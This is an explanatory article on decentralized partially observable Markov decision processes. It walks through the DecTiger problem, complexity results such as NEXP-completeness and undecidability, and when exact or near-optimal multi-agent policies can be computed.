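# Exact and near-optimal policies for distributed autonomous systems, and what the difference means for safety

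## What is an optimal policy for a distributed system?

A distributed autonomous system is a group of machines or programs, called agents, that pursue one goal while each chooses its own actions based on its own observations. Examples include rovers surveying a planet together, the sensors of a tracking network, and a group of drones that has lost radio contact. An agent's policy is a rule that specifies what it does after anything it might observe. The optimal policy for the whole system is the combination of these rules, one per agent, with the highest expected total reward.

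That definition is exact, but engineers can compute the optimal policy only for small or specially structured problems. For other problems, they deploy approximations. They still need a precise definition of the optimum to measure how much worse an approximation performs, and to assess whether a near-optimal one is also safe.

The subject has roots in economics, where Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied one-off decisions by teams in the 1950s and 1960s. In 2000, *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, defined the model that most researchers now use, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). The Dec-POMDP generalises two older models of a single decision-maker: the Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the full state of the world at every step, and the partially observable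 Markov decision process (POMDP), in which it sees only evidence about the state. A Dec-POMDP has several agents, each with its own evidence.

### The model

At each time step, the world is in one state s from a finite set, and each agent i picks a local action aᵢ. The local actions together form the joint action a. The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and each agent receives a local observation oᵢ. The local observations together form the joint observation o, which has probability O(o | a, s′). The team earns a single shared reward R(s, a). The horizon h is the number of steps, and the distribution b₀ gives the probability of each starting state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the joint action.

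The running example in *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016), a team of recycling robots in an office, illustrates these components. The state consists of the robots' positions, their battery levels and the amount of trash in every can. A robot can move, pick up a can or recharge. It observes its own position and battery level, and the cans and robots within sensor range. Two robots earn a large reward for emptying a large can together, and one robot earns a small reward for emptying a small can. A flat battery or an overflowing can incurs a penalty for the team.

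An agent's observation history is everything it has observed so far, in order. A local policy πᵢ maps every possible observation history of agent i to an action, and a joint policy π is a tuple of local policies, one for each agent. The history can leave out the agent's own past actions because its policy and earlier observations determine them. The team also gains nothing from randomised policies. With the other agents' policies held fixed, the result of a randomised policy is a weighted average of the results of deterministic policies, and the best of those does at least as well as the average.

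The value of a joint policy is the expected sum of the rewards over the horizon:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(sₕ₋₁, aₕ₋₁) ]

The expectation runs over the starting state, the state changes and the observations, with every agent acting on π. For two agents with observation histories θ₁ and θ₂, the joint action is a = (π₁(θ₁), π₂(θ₂)), and the value from step t onwards obeys a recursion:

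Vₜ(s, θ₁, θ₂) = R(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) · O(o₁, o₂ | a, s′) · Vₜ₊₁(s′, θ₁o₁, θ₂o₂)

The sum is over all next states and all pairs of observations, and θ₁o₁ is the old history followed by the new observation. At the last step only the first term remains, so a program can start there and work backwards. A joint policy is optimal if no other joint policy has a higher value. Several joint policies can be optimal, and V∗ is the value they share.

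Problems without a fixed end need one change: a discount factor shrinks later rewards so that the infinite sum stays finite.

### What the model describes, and what it assumes

In many distributed systems, several controllers act on one process but cannot pool what they know at every step. *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2005) lists space rovers, coordinated helicopter flights, load balancing between queues, sensor networks and radio channels on which two simultaneous messages collide. Oliehoek and Amato add traffic lights and network routers. Sometimes a link is missing or unreliable. *Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A∗ for Dec-POMDPs* (Koops, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) describes communication in the typical setting as "impossible, ineffective, or lossy". In other cases the link works, but using it takes too much time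 or other resources. Bernstein and colleagues point out that two robots pushing a box can talk, but that talking takes time away from pushing.

Agents in this model can communicate, but sending a message uses a step. If one agent can mark a blackboard and another can observe the mark, the first can send the second a message, and the planner has to decide when doing so is worth a step. A radio link that drops half its packets can be modeled the same way, with transmitting as an action and a probability of one half that the other agent observes the message. If agents could share every observation instantly, without noise or penalty, they would amount to a single decision-maker, and an ordinary POMDP would describe them.

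Other assumptions are stronger. The planner has the probabilities T and O and the reward function R before it starts. Reinforcement learning drops this assumption and has agents learn good behaviour through repeated interaction with the world or a simulator. The agents also share one reward, so none can gain at the team's expense. If each agent instead has its own reward, the problem becomes a partially observable stochastic game, in which "the best joint policy" no longer has one obvious meaning.

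Planning also happens before execution. One planner with access to the whole model works out all the local policies together and gives each agent its own. The agents then act independently. *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) describes this arrangement as "execution is distributed but planning is centralized". No agent knows what the others are seeing or doing at run time, but each knows the policies the others follow. The agents do not observe the rewards they earn, since a reward could reveal something about the state. If a real robot can sense its reward, the modeller has to include that signal among its observations.

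### The decentralized tiger problem

Nair and colleagues introduced the decentralized tiger problem, or DecTiger, a small problem that has been the field's test case ever since. Two agents face two doors. A tiger is behind one door and a treasure is behind the other, with both arrangements equally likely at the start. At every step, each agent listens, opens the left door, or opens the right door.

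If both agents listen, the tiger stays where it is, and each agent independently hears it on the correct side with probability 0.85 and on the wrong side otherwise. If either agent opens any door, the problem resets, with the tiger equally likely to be behind either door, and both agents hear an uninformative noise from a random side. Play then continues until the horizon, so a team can win the treasure or meet the tiger more than once.

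The team's reward depends on both actions and on where the tiger is:

| Joint action | Tiger behind left door | Tiger behind right door |
|---|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 | −2 |
| Both open left | −50 | +20 |
| Both open right | +20 | −50 |
| One opens left, the other opens right | −100 | −100 |
| One listens, the other opens left | −101 | +9 |
| One listens, the other opens right | +9 | −101 |

The textbook by Oliehoek and Amato reprints the same numbers. Most of them are sums of simple parts. Each agent that listens subtracts 1 from the team's reward, and each agent that opens the treasure door adds 10. The tiger subtracts 100 if one agent meets it alone, but only 50 in total if both agents meet it together. The exception is the row for opposite doors, where the agent that finds the treasure adds nothing.

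Even in this small problem, the number of joint policies grows quickly with the horizon h. An agent starts with an empty history and has two possible histories after one observation, four after two, and so on. Its policy must specify an action for each of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(h−1) = 2^h − 1 histories. With three actions available for each history, one agent has 3^(2^h − 1) local policies, and the pair has 3^(2(2^h − 1)) joint policies.

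| Horizon | Histories per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 15 | about 2 × 10^14 |
| 5 | 31 | about 4 × 10^29 |
| 6 | 63 | about 10^60 |

A machine that evaluated a billion joint policies a second would take about two and a half days to evaluate them all for horizon 4, and about 12 trillion years for horizon 5. More observations make the search even longer, because with k ≥ 2 possible observations per step, an agent's policy must specify an action for each of (k^h − 1)/(k − 1) histories over horizon h.

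Horizon 2 is small enough to work through by hand. The best of the 729 joint policies has both agents listen twice, for a value of −4. It looks timid. The tempting alternative is to listen once and then have each agent open the door away from the noise it heard. Both agents hear correctly with probability 0.85² = 0.7225, both hear wrongly with probability 0.0225, and they hear opposite sides with probability 0.255. The value is

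−2 + 0.7225 × 20 + 0.0225 × (−50) + 0.255 × (−100) ≈ −14.2

Nearly all the loss comes from the last term, which covers the roughly one run in four where the agents disagree and open different doors. If they could share their observations after the first step, they would open a door only when they agreed and listen again otherwise, and the value would rise to about +10.8. Being unable to share one observation lowers the team's optimal value by almost 15 points over two steps.

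### Why an agent cannot just track the state

A single agent with imperfect sensors can discard its history and keep only a belief, which is the probability of each state given everything it has done and observed. It updates the belief by Bayes' rule after every step. In a single-agent tiger problem, after hearing two noises from the left, the agent believes the tiger is behind the left door with probability 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. To choose its next action, it needs only that probability and the number of steps remaining.

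With a partner, a 0.97 probability that the tiger is on the left is no longer enough for an agent to choose its action. Suppose that both agents have listened twice and agent 1 heard the tiger on the left both times. The value of opening the right door next depends on what its partner will do, even though agent 1's belief about the tiger stays the same. Opening that door is worth about +17.9 at that step if the partner's policy is to open the right door whatever it has heard, about +5.7 if the partner is certain to listen, and −100 if the partner is certain to open the left door.

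The partner's action depends in turn on what it has heard. Suppose the partner opens the opposite door after two noises from the same side and listens again after one from each side. Given what agent 1 has heard, the probability that the partner has also heard "left" twice is 0.70, that it has heard one noise from each side is 0.255, and that it has heard "right" twice is 0.044. Although the last case is unlikely, it lowers the expected reward of opening the door by 4.4 points.

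When the partner opens a door while agent 1 listens, the tiger's position resets and agent 1 hears a random noise. Oliehoek and Amato note that agent 1 cannot distinguish this noise from a real one, so it cannot tell that its earlier evidence about the tiger's position has become worthless. Even to compute the probability that the tiger is on the left, agent 1 has to know its partner's policy and estimate how likely the partner's observations were to have led it to open a door.

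Nair and colleagues replaced the simple belief with a larger one that gives a probability for every pair of a state and an observation history of the partner. If the partner's policy is fixed, an agent that tracks this larger belief faces an ordinary single-agent problem and can compute its best reply. In DecTiger, a lone agent needs two probabilities, while the larger belief has 64 after five observations and doubles in size with each further step.

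However, an agent's best reply depends on its partner's policy, and the planner has to choose both. If the partner's policy changes, agent 1's probabilities change, and its best action may change too. Two local policies can each be the best reply to the other and still perform worse together than another pair. Optimality therefore belongs to the combination of policies, and a planner cannot find an optimal joint policy by solving each agent's problem separately. Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding one is NEXP-complete, which rules out any polynomial-time algorithm.

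### The optimality gap and ε-optimal policies

The natural measure of how far a policy π falls short of optimal is the optimality gap, V∗ − V(π). At horizon 2 in DecTiger, listening once and then opening a door has a gap of about 10.2, while listening twice has a gap of zero. Only listening is far from optimal at horizon 6, where it collects −12. Koops and colleagues computed an optimal value of 10.38 for that horizon, so the gap is more than 22.

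The gap is measured in units of reward, so its size means little without the reward table. In DecTiger, a gap of 2 equals the penalty for one step in which both agents listen. Multiplying every reward by ten would raise the same policy's gap to 20 without changing how the agents behave. The gap is also a difference between averages over many runs, so it doesn't directly measure how bad the worst runs are. For example, the optimal policy at horizon 6 has a gap of zero but still sometimes opens the tiger's door.

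A joint policy is ε-optimal if someone has proved that its gap is at most ε. V∗ is usually unknown, but the proof needs only an upper bound U, a number that provably no joint policy's value can exceed. Since V(π) ≤ V∗ ≤ U, the gap is at most U − V(π). Algorithms that guarantee ε-optimal policies work by reducing this difference to ε or less.

One way to get an upper bound is to assume that the agents can communicate, because agents with more information can always ignore it and do no worse. For DecTiger at horizon 2, this gives U ≈ 10.8. Listening twice is optimal for this problem, but this bound certifies it only to within 14.8 of the optimum. A large certified ε can therefore result from a loose bound as well as from a poor policy.

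## Why can the optimal policy rarely be computed?

Trying every joint policy, the crudest method, becomes infeasible for DecTiger at horizon 5. Koops and colleagues found the optimum at horizon 6 without exhaustive search, but no algorithm can be fast on every Dec-POMDP, because Bernstein and colleagues proved that the general problem is NEXP-complete.

### The complexity classes

Complexity theorists classify families of problems by how the worst-case time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. For a Dec-POMDP, the input consists of the states, actions and observations, the probability and reward tables, and the horizon. The theory uses yes-or-no questions, so the problem becomes deciding whether some joint policy has a value of at least a given number K. Finding the optimal policy is at least as hard as answering this question.

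| Class | What its problems have in common | Planning problem complete for the class |
|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm solves them in polynomial time | One agent that sees the state (MDP) |
| PSPACE | An algorithm solves them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | One agent with partial observations (POMDP) |
| NEXP | An algorithm can check a proposed solution in exponential time | Two or more agents with separate observations (Dec-POMDP) |

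NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and EXP contains those that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. Each class in the sequence P, NP, PSPACE, EXP, NEXP includes all the classes before it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently. Such a translation is called a reduction. A fast algorithm for one complete problem would therefore give fast algorithms for every problem in the class.

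Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis established the two single-agent results in 1987. In 2000, Bernstein and colleagues proved that Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete with two or more agents. All three results concern finite horizons, and Bernstein and colleagues assume a horizon shorter than the number of states. Without a limit of this kind, a horizon written in a few digits could require an extremely long plan.

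### Why a second agent makes planning harder

An agent that sees the state needs only a table with one action for each state and time step. With 100 states and 50 steps, the table has 5,000 entries, and a program can fill them in by working backwards from the last step.

An agent with partial observations needs an action for each of exponentially many histories, but a program can work through them one at a time. It follows a history to the end, records the value of the best action, erases its working and moves on to the next. This may take exponentially long, but it needs only a polynomial amount of memory, so the problem is in PSPACE.

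The method depends on choosing the best action after each history independently of the choices after other histories, which is not possible with two agents. Agent 1 must take the same action after hearing "left, left" whether its partner heard "left, left" or "right, left", because it cannot tell these cases apart. A program that chose an action for the first case and erased its working could choose a different action for the second, and Agent 1 could not carry out the resulting plan. The program has to keep its choices consistent across all the branches, and a complete list of those choices is exponentially long. At horizon 30 in DecTiger, each agent's policy covers more than a billion histories.

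This also explains why the problem is in NEXP. An algorithm can read a proposed joint policy and compute its value in exponential time. The harder half of the proof shows that no substantially easier method works in general.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

Theorists have proved that P and EXP are different classes. Since NEXP contains EXP, a NEXP-complete problem cannot have a polynomial-time algorithm, even if P equals NP. But nobody has proved that P and PSPACE differ, so a polynomial-time algorithm for single-agent POMDPs remains possible, though few theorists expect one.

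Stronger claims about running time depend on an unproven conjecture. If EXP and NEXP are different, as most theorists believe, then the worst-case time for Dec-POMDPs grows faster than any exponential of the form 2^(n^k), where n is the length of the input and k is a constant. Exhaustive search takes doubly exponential time, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially, as in the 3^(2(2^h − 1)) joint policies for DecTiger. Allen (2009), in *Agent Interactions in Decentralized Environments*, argues that the practical complexity seems to be of this order, since the only generally optimal method has to search an exponentially large space of exponentially long solutions. Nobody has proved that every algorithm must take that long. Even if EXP and NEXP were equal, the problem would still take exponential time in the worst case.

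Nobody has proved that Dec-POMDPs are harder than POMDPs either, because PSPACE and NEXP might conceivably be the same class. Bernstein and colleagues therefore claim only "stronger evidence" that no efficient method converts a Dec-POMDP into an equivalent POMDP.

### The tiling problem

Bernstein and colleagues showed that Dec-POMDPs are as hard as any problem in NEXP by starting from a puzzle already known to be NEXP-complete. The puzzle consists of a square board, a set of tile types and two lists of permitted neighbours, one horizontal and one vertical. The task is to decide whether the board can be filled using only permitted neighbours, with tile 0 in the lower-left corner.

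The puzzle is difficult because a short input can describe a very large board. Thirty binary digits can specify a board about a billion squares wide, with roughly 10^18 squares in all, so a solution can be exponentially longer than the input. Allen (2015), in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, points out that the puzzle is NP-complete only if the input gives the width in unary, with one mark per square of width.

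The reduction turns the puzzle into a quiz for two agents. Each agent is given the position of one random square and names a tile for it, without knowing its partner's square. The team loses a point if the answers break a rule and otherwise scores zero. If both agents get the same square, they must name the same tile, and it must be tile 0 if the square is the lower-left corner. If agent 2's square is directly to the right of agent 1's, or directly above it, the two tiles must be permitted neighbours. For any other pair of squares, all answers are accepted.

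A board of two squares by two, with two tile types, is small enough to check by hand. Suppose that neighbouring tiles must always differ. The only solution is a chequerboard:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Upper row | 1 | 0 |
| Lower row | 0 | 1 |

The agents can memorise this board before the quiz and answer from it. They never lose a point, so the optimal value is 0.

If the side-by-side rule stays the same but the vertical rule changes so that the upper of two tiles must always be tile 0, no solution exists. Both squares in the upper row must then hold tile 0, but tiles side by side must differ. The best the agents can do is memorise a board that breaks one rule, such as one with 0 and 1 in the lower row and 0 and 0 in the upper row. This policy fails on one of the 16 equally likely pairs of questions, when agent 1 gets the upper-left square and agent 2 gets the upper-right, so its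 value is −1/16.

No joint policy can score above 0. To score 0, the agents must give the same answer whenever they are asked about the same square, so their answers describe a single board. They must also pass every test of neighbouring squares, which means the board obeys all the rules. A joint policy with value 0 therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and anyone who could compute the optimal value could tell whether it has one.

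The argument depends on each agent knowing only its own square. If both agents knew both squares, they could answer 0 and 1 when asked about the two upper squares and find an acceptable pair of answers to every other question, so they would score 0 even on a board that has no solution.

### Fitting a huge board into a small model

For a large board, a model with a separate state for every square would be exponentially larger than the puzzle, and the translation would no longer be efficient. Bernstein and colleagues therefore reveal each address one bit at a time, without storing the full address in the model's state. Only the agents retain the addresses, because their policies can use their full observation histories.

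The agents could then lie about which squares they were given, so the model includes a spot check. Bernstein and colleagues trace one run on a board four squares wide, with rows and columns numbered from 0 and each number given with its lowest bit first:

1. Select: the model fixes one address bit for each agent and remembers it. In this run, agent 1's third bit and agent 2's second bit will both be 1. Each agent can see which bit the model is keeping for its partner, but not which one it is keeping for the agent itself.
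2. Generate: the agents receive their addresses. Agent 1 gets 1, 0, 1, 0, meaning column 1, row 1. Agent 2 gets 0, 1, 1, 0, meaning column 2, row 1.
3. Query: agent 1 names tile 0 and agent 2 names tile 1.
4. Echo: both agents repeat their addresses bit by bit. An agent that gets its remembered bit wrong costs the team a point. Meanwhile a small automaton compares the two streams and works out that agent 2's square is immediately to the right of agent 1's.
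5. Test: tile 1 may stand to the right of tile 0 on this board, so the team loses nothing.

An agent cannot gain by lying about its address. It doesn't know which of its bits the model is checking, so any false bit might incur a penalty. All rewards are zero or negative, so any chance of a penalty makes the expected total negative. The echo also comes after the query, so the agents cannot use what they learn from it about their relative positions to choose their tiles.

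The proof has to account for the fact that each agent knows one bit of its partner's address. If that bit matches the corresponding bit of the agent's own address, the partner might have the same square, so the agent has to name the tile its partner would name there. The answers in these cases determine a single board. Neighbouring squares always share at least one address bit, because they have either the same row bits or the same column bits. Every neighbour rule therefore has some chance of being tested in these cases, so a team that scores 0 must have a board that satisfies all the rules.

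The finished model is small. A board of width n needs 4 log₂ n + 4 steps, which is 12 steps for the run above and 124 for the board with 10^18 squares. The number of states also grows only polynomially with the length of the puzzle's description.

If the two agents in the model pooled their observations, they would know the exact state at every step. A Dec-POMDP with this property is called a decentralized Markov decision process, or Dec-MDP. The original 2000 proof that Dec-MDPs are NEXP-complete needed three agents, but the version published in 2002 needs only two. The difficulty therefore comes from dividing the information between the agents, not from poor sensors.

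On a large board, a policy that breaks a rule can score almost as well as one that breaks none. On the board with 10^18 squares, a policy that breaks a single rule loses a point in about one run in 10^36. The tiling proof therefore shows only that finding the exact optimum is hard, and a separate proof is needed to show that finding a near-optimal policy is also hard.

### When the horizon is infinite

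When the horizon is finite, an algorithm can at least find the optimal joint policy by trying every one, but when it is infinite, no algorithm can reliably find an optimal policy, even for one agent. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved this for single-agent POMDPs by adapting a known result about probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton reads a string of symbols and changes state at random after each one, with fixed probabilities. The known result is that no algorithm can always determine whether some string, of any length, leads the automaton to accept with a probability above a given threshold.

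If an agent receives no useful observations, its plan is a sequence of actions, just as the automaton's input is a sequence of symbols. Asking whether a sufficiently reliable plan exists is then the same as asking whether a suitable string exists. A program that tries longer and longer plans will eventually find a good enough one if there is one, but there is no general method for determining that none exists and the search should stop.

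The journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, extends the result to a broad range of objectives, including total reward with and without discounting. The result applies whenever the horizon is infinite or indefinite and the agent has only probabilistic information about the state.

The result also holds for Dec-POMDPs, because a POMDP is a Dec-POMDP with one agent. It holds for Dec-MDPs too, even though their agents jointly know the state. Bernstein and colleagues show this by adding to any POMDP a dummy agent that sees the state but cannot affect anything. Together the two agents know the state, so the problem is a Dec-MDP, but the agent that acts is no better informed than before.

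Only the exact question is undecidable. With discounting, rewards far enough in the future add almost nothing to the total, so a planner can cut off the horizon at a distant step and keep the error as small as needed. The remaining finite problem may still be far too large to solve.

### Which kinds of structure help

In many real systems, the agents affect one another only in limited ways. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) gives the example of two robots that have to meet on a grid as soon as possible. Each robot knows its own position but cannot see the other, and each move may fail and leave the robot where it was. One robot's movements do not affect where the other goes or what it observes. They are linked only by their joint reward for meeting.

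In this case, a robot can discard its history and keep only its current position and the time, because the route it took gives it no further information about where its partner is. On a 10 × 10 grid with 20 steps, a local policy is a table of at most 2,000 entries. A policy that depended on the full history would have to cover 2^20 − 1 histories, or about a million, since each move either succeeds or fails.

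Because the policies are now short, an algorithm can check a proposed pair in polynomial time, and the problem drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete. The number of possible tables is still exponential. The proof requires that the agents' observations together reveal the full state. Goldman and Zilberstein left open whether the problem becomes any easier than NEXP without this condition, for example when the terrain affects the robots' movements but neither robot can sense it.

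The result requires the robots' movements and observations to be independent, a condition that is easily broken. Their movements are not independent if they can push the same obstacle from opposite sides, and their observations are not independent if one robot carries a lamp that changes what the other can see.

Separating the agents' rewards does not help as much as separating their movements and observations. In *Complexity of Decentralized Control* (2009), Allen and Zilberstein proved that a problem in which only the rewards are independent is still NEXP-complete. They modified the tiling quiz so that each agent receives its own reward, but one agent's actions can still change the situation the other faces. An agent maximizing only its own reward must therefore still reason about everything its partner might have seen and done.

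They found the same for other restricted kinds of interaction. In one of their examples, two people go about separate business but share one rowboat, so once one has crossed the stream in it, the other cannot. Problems of this type are NEXP-complete in general, even though the only interaction is that one agent's choices limit the other's available actions.

The table compares these cases for finite horizons. In all of them, the agents' combined observations reveal the full state.

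| How the agents affect one another | Example | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Two robots with unrelated jobs | P-complete |
| Through a single shared goal, with every action costing the same | Two rovers returning to one lander | P-complete |
| Through a joint reward only | Two robots rewarded for meeting | NP-complete |
| Through a few events, at most about the logarithm of the number of states | One rover must finish a task before another can start | In NP |
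| Through many events, in proportion to the number of states | The same, with many linked tasks | NEXP-complete |
| Through the actions available to each | Two people sharing a rowboat | NEXP-complete |
| Through movements and observations, with separate rewards | Two rovers pushing the same obstacle | NEXP-complete |

The rovers returning to a lander are an easy case because each can take its own best route, and nothing it learns on the way could make another destination better. With several possible meeting points, a delayed rover might do better to switch to another one. The problem is then as easy as before only if switching never helps.

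### What communication changes

When agents share every observation freely and instantly, they act as a single decision-maker, which lowers the complexity. A Dec-MDP becomes an ordinary MDP and drops from NEXP-complete to P-complete, while a Dec-POMDP becomes a POMDP and drops to PSPACE-complete.

When messages carry a penalty, finding the optimal policy is as hard in the worst case as it is without communication. Goldman and Zilberstein explain that the penalty could be so high that the best policy is never to send anything, so a planner that handles every case must also be able to solve the problem without communication. If all messages carry the same penalty and each exchange reveals the full state, the agents lose nothing by sending only their latest observation. This makes it easy to choose what to send, but not when to send it.

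A fast, dependable link between agents can therefore greatly reduce the computation needed, but this simplification holds only while the link works. A policy computed on the assumption of perfect communication does not specify what an agent should do when a message fails to arrive, and a planner that allows for lost messages has to solve the general problem again.

### Do worst-case results matter in practice?

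A NEXP-completeness proof describes how the running time grows on the hardest instances, so it does not show that any particular problem is hard. For some families of problems, the instances people meet in practice are much easier than the worst case. Allen and Zilberstein acknowledge this about their own results. They note that specialised methods had solved interesting problems with event-based interactions and restricted actions in reasonable time, and that the average difficulty of Dec-POMDPs was an open question. That question may not have a definite answer, since it is unclear what an average planning problem would be.

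In his 2009 thesis, Allen reports that worst-case complexity had been a reliable guide to how hard problems were in practice for general-purpose solvers. The best exact methods of the time could solve only very small problems, typically with two agents and a handful of actions and observations each. Solvers have improved since then, so the sizes he gives are out of date, and the practical limit has to be measured rather than deduced from the worst-case theorem.

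Some features of a problem help predict how hard it will be. Allen defined an "influence gap", which measures how unequally the agents control the system. In his experiments, an exact algorithm tended to do better on problems with a larger gap. This fits the explanation for the difficulty, because when one agent has most of the control, planning is closer to the single-agent case and the agents' separate choices can interfere with each other in fewer ways. The hardest problems tend to be those in which several agents have equal influence and none can see what the others see.

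## Is a near-optimal policy easier to compute?

A near-optimal policy is no easier to compute in the worst case. *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein, 2003) proves that finding an ε-optimal joint policy for a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value of at least V∗ − ε on every problem. *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of the hardness to a "silent coordination dilemma", in which the agents have to coordinate without common knowledge of the situation.

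Tolerating a small error may not make a policy easier to compute, as the tiling quiz shows. On the board with 10^18 squares, breaking a single rule barely lowers the average score if the penalty for a wrong answer is one point. If the penalty is 10^45 points, breaking any rule lowers the average score by far more than one point. The model is only slightly longer, because writing 10^45 takes 46 digits. If the puzzle has a solution, a team within one point of the optimum must now obey every rule, so finding a near-optimal policy is again as hard as solving the puzzle.

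A relative guarantee fails for a simpler reason. When a solution exists, the smallest possible loss is zero, so a policy whose loss is at most twice the minimum must also have zero loss.

Approximation is hard for single agents too. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) shows that, for several kinds of POMDP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the optimum unless certain complexity classes are equal. For an agent that uses its full history over a finite horizon, those classes are P and PSPACE. Unlike the result for teams, this one therefore depends on the unproven conjecture that P and PSPACE differ.

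All these theorems concern guarantees that hold on every problem. Some kinds of problem have features that make a guarantee possible.

### Discounting

With an infinite horizon, no algorithm can always find an optimal policy, but discounting makes an ε-optimal one computable. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Amato and colleagues, 2014, first published in 2009) describes a method that finds an ε-optimal joint policy for any number of agents, using finite time and memory.

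A rough calculation for DecTiger shows how far ahead a planner has to look. Suppose that each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. The team's reward at any step lies between −101 and +20, a range of 121 points, so two policies that agree for the first h steps can differ in value by at most

0.9^h × 121 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,210 × 0.9^h

This falls below one point at h = 68. A planner could therefore find the best policy for the first 68 steps, let the agents do anything afterwards, and still come within one point of the optimum. The computation would eventually finish, but each agent has about 3 × 10^20 possible histories over 68 steps.

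The paper's method represents policies more compactly, as finite-state controllers. A controller has a fixed number of memory nodes. Each node specifies an action, and the agent's next observation determines the next node. The agent therefore remembers only some features of its history. With so little memory, acting at random can help, because an agent that has forgotten where it has been might otherwise repeat the same unproductive loop forever. The agents may also share a source of random numbers, which lets them coordinate their random choices without exchanging observations.

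The algorithm alternates between enlarging the controllers and simplifying them. The enlarging step adds a node for every combination of an action and a choice of next node for each observation. In DecTiger, a controller with 10 nodes gains 3 × 10² = 300 in one step and 3 × 310² = 288,300 in the next. The simplifying step uses linear programming to remove unneeded nodes or to improve the controller's value at the same size. This slows the growth but does not stop it. According to the paper, the algorithm usually runs out of resources before reaching an optimal solution. A second, heuristic version finds better policies in practice but lacks the guarantee.

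Without discounting, even approximation can be impossible. A system that runs indefinitely might instead aim for the highest average reward per step, so that the distant future counts as much as the present. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) notes that the undecidability proof by Madani and colleagues covers this case, so no algorithm can approximate the best long-run average for every POMDP. Cutting the horizon off at a distant step no longer works, because the steps beyond it determine the average.

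Asadi and colleagues show that approximation becomes possible again if the agent has some chance of learning the exact state at every step. A sensor that reports either the true value or nothing has this property. The problem is then EXP-complete, so it can be solved in exponential time but provably not in polynomial time. With rewards between 0 and 1, it is just as hard for any fixed error below one half, so allowing a larger error does not help much.

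### Informative observations

A single agent can plan much faster if its observations always give useful information about the state. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi showed this in 2022 for POMDPs that satisfy a condition called observability, which requires any two substantially different beliefs about the state to predict substantially different probabilities for the next observation. In the single-agent tiger problem, when the agent listens, the predictions from any two beliefs differ by 70% as much as the beliefs do. When it opens a door, the observation is noise and the predictions are identical, so the complete problem does not meet the condition.

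Under this condition, an agent gradually forgets any errors in its initial belief, and it can plan well using only its recent history. The resulting algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows roughly like n^(log n). For n = 1,000, with logarithms to base 2, this is about 10^30, compared with about 10^301 for 2^n, but the algorithm is still far too slow for a large problem. Golowich and colleagues also showed that no substantially faster algorithm exists if the exponential time hypothesis is true. This widely believed conjecture states that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve.

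*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) replaces observability with a weaker condition. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some decoder, using only the latest observation, guesses the state correctly with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is. The paper's algorithm relies on long runs of wrong guesses being very unlikely. If the decoder is right half the time, the chance that it is wrong 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so at least one of the last 20 guesses was almost certainly right.

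If the agent knew which guess was right, it could discard everything before that guess and compute its belief from there. Because it does not know, the algorithm keeps a probability that the last right guess was one step ago, two steps ago, and so on. Those probabilities, together with the recent actions and observations, are enough to choose a near-optimal action. The algorithm rounds the probabilities to a grid fine enough to keep the total error below ε, which leaves a finite number of cases to plan for.

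Every POMDP is decodable to some degree, because a decoder that guesses at random among S states is right with probability 1/S. The speed-up is useful only if ρ stays reasonably large as the number of states grows. Engineers can check this before they start, since a linear programme finds the best decoder in polynomial time. Finding the best constant for the observability condition, by contrast, is NP-hard.

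These results do not extend directly to teams. An observation can reveal a lot about the state but little about what a partner has seen. Dec-MDPs are NEXP-complete even though the agents' pooled observations reveal the state exactly.

### Hierarchical information sharing

For teams, it helps more if some agents know what others know. Peralez and colleagues study teams arranged in a chain of command, in which each agent instantly learns everything its subordinate sees and does. The top agent therefore knows everything the others know, while the bottom agent knows only its own history. In one of their examples, a platoon of self-driving vehicles, each vehicle passes its data to the one behind it. With two agents, this is equivalent to a perfect one-way link.

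The chain removes much of the planner's work in keeping the agents' choices consistent. Suppose there are two agents and agent 2 is the superior. Agent 2 knows agent 1's history and therefore its action, so the planner can work out agent 2's best action after each history separately. The planner can then do the same for agent 1 by averaging over what agent 2 might know and how agent 2 would respond. At each step, the planner makes a series of small decisions instead of one large joint decision.

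The hierarchy reduces the amount of work exponentially. For two agents with three actions, two observations and three steps, Peralez and colleagues' formulas for the amount of work contain a factor of about 2.5 million with the hierarchy and 3^46,656, a number with more than 22,000 digits, without it. Both figures are upper limits, so a good program may need less work in either case.

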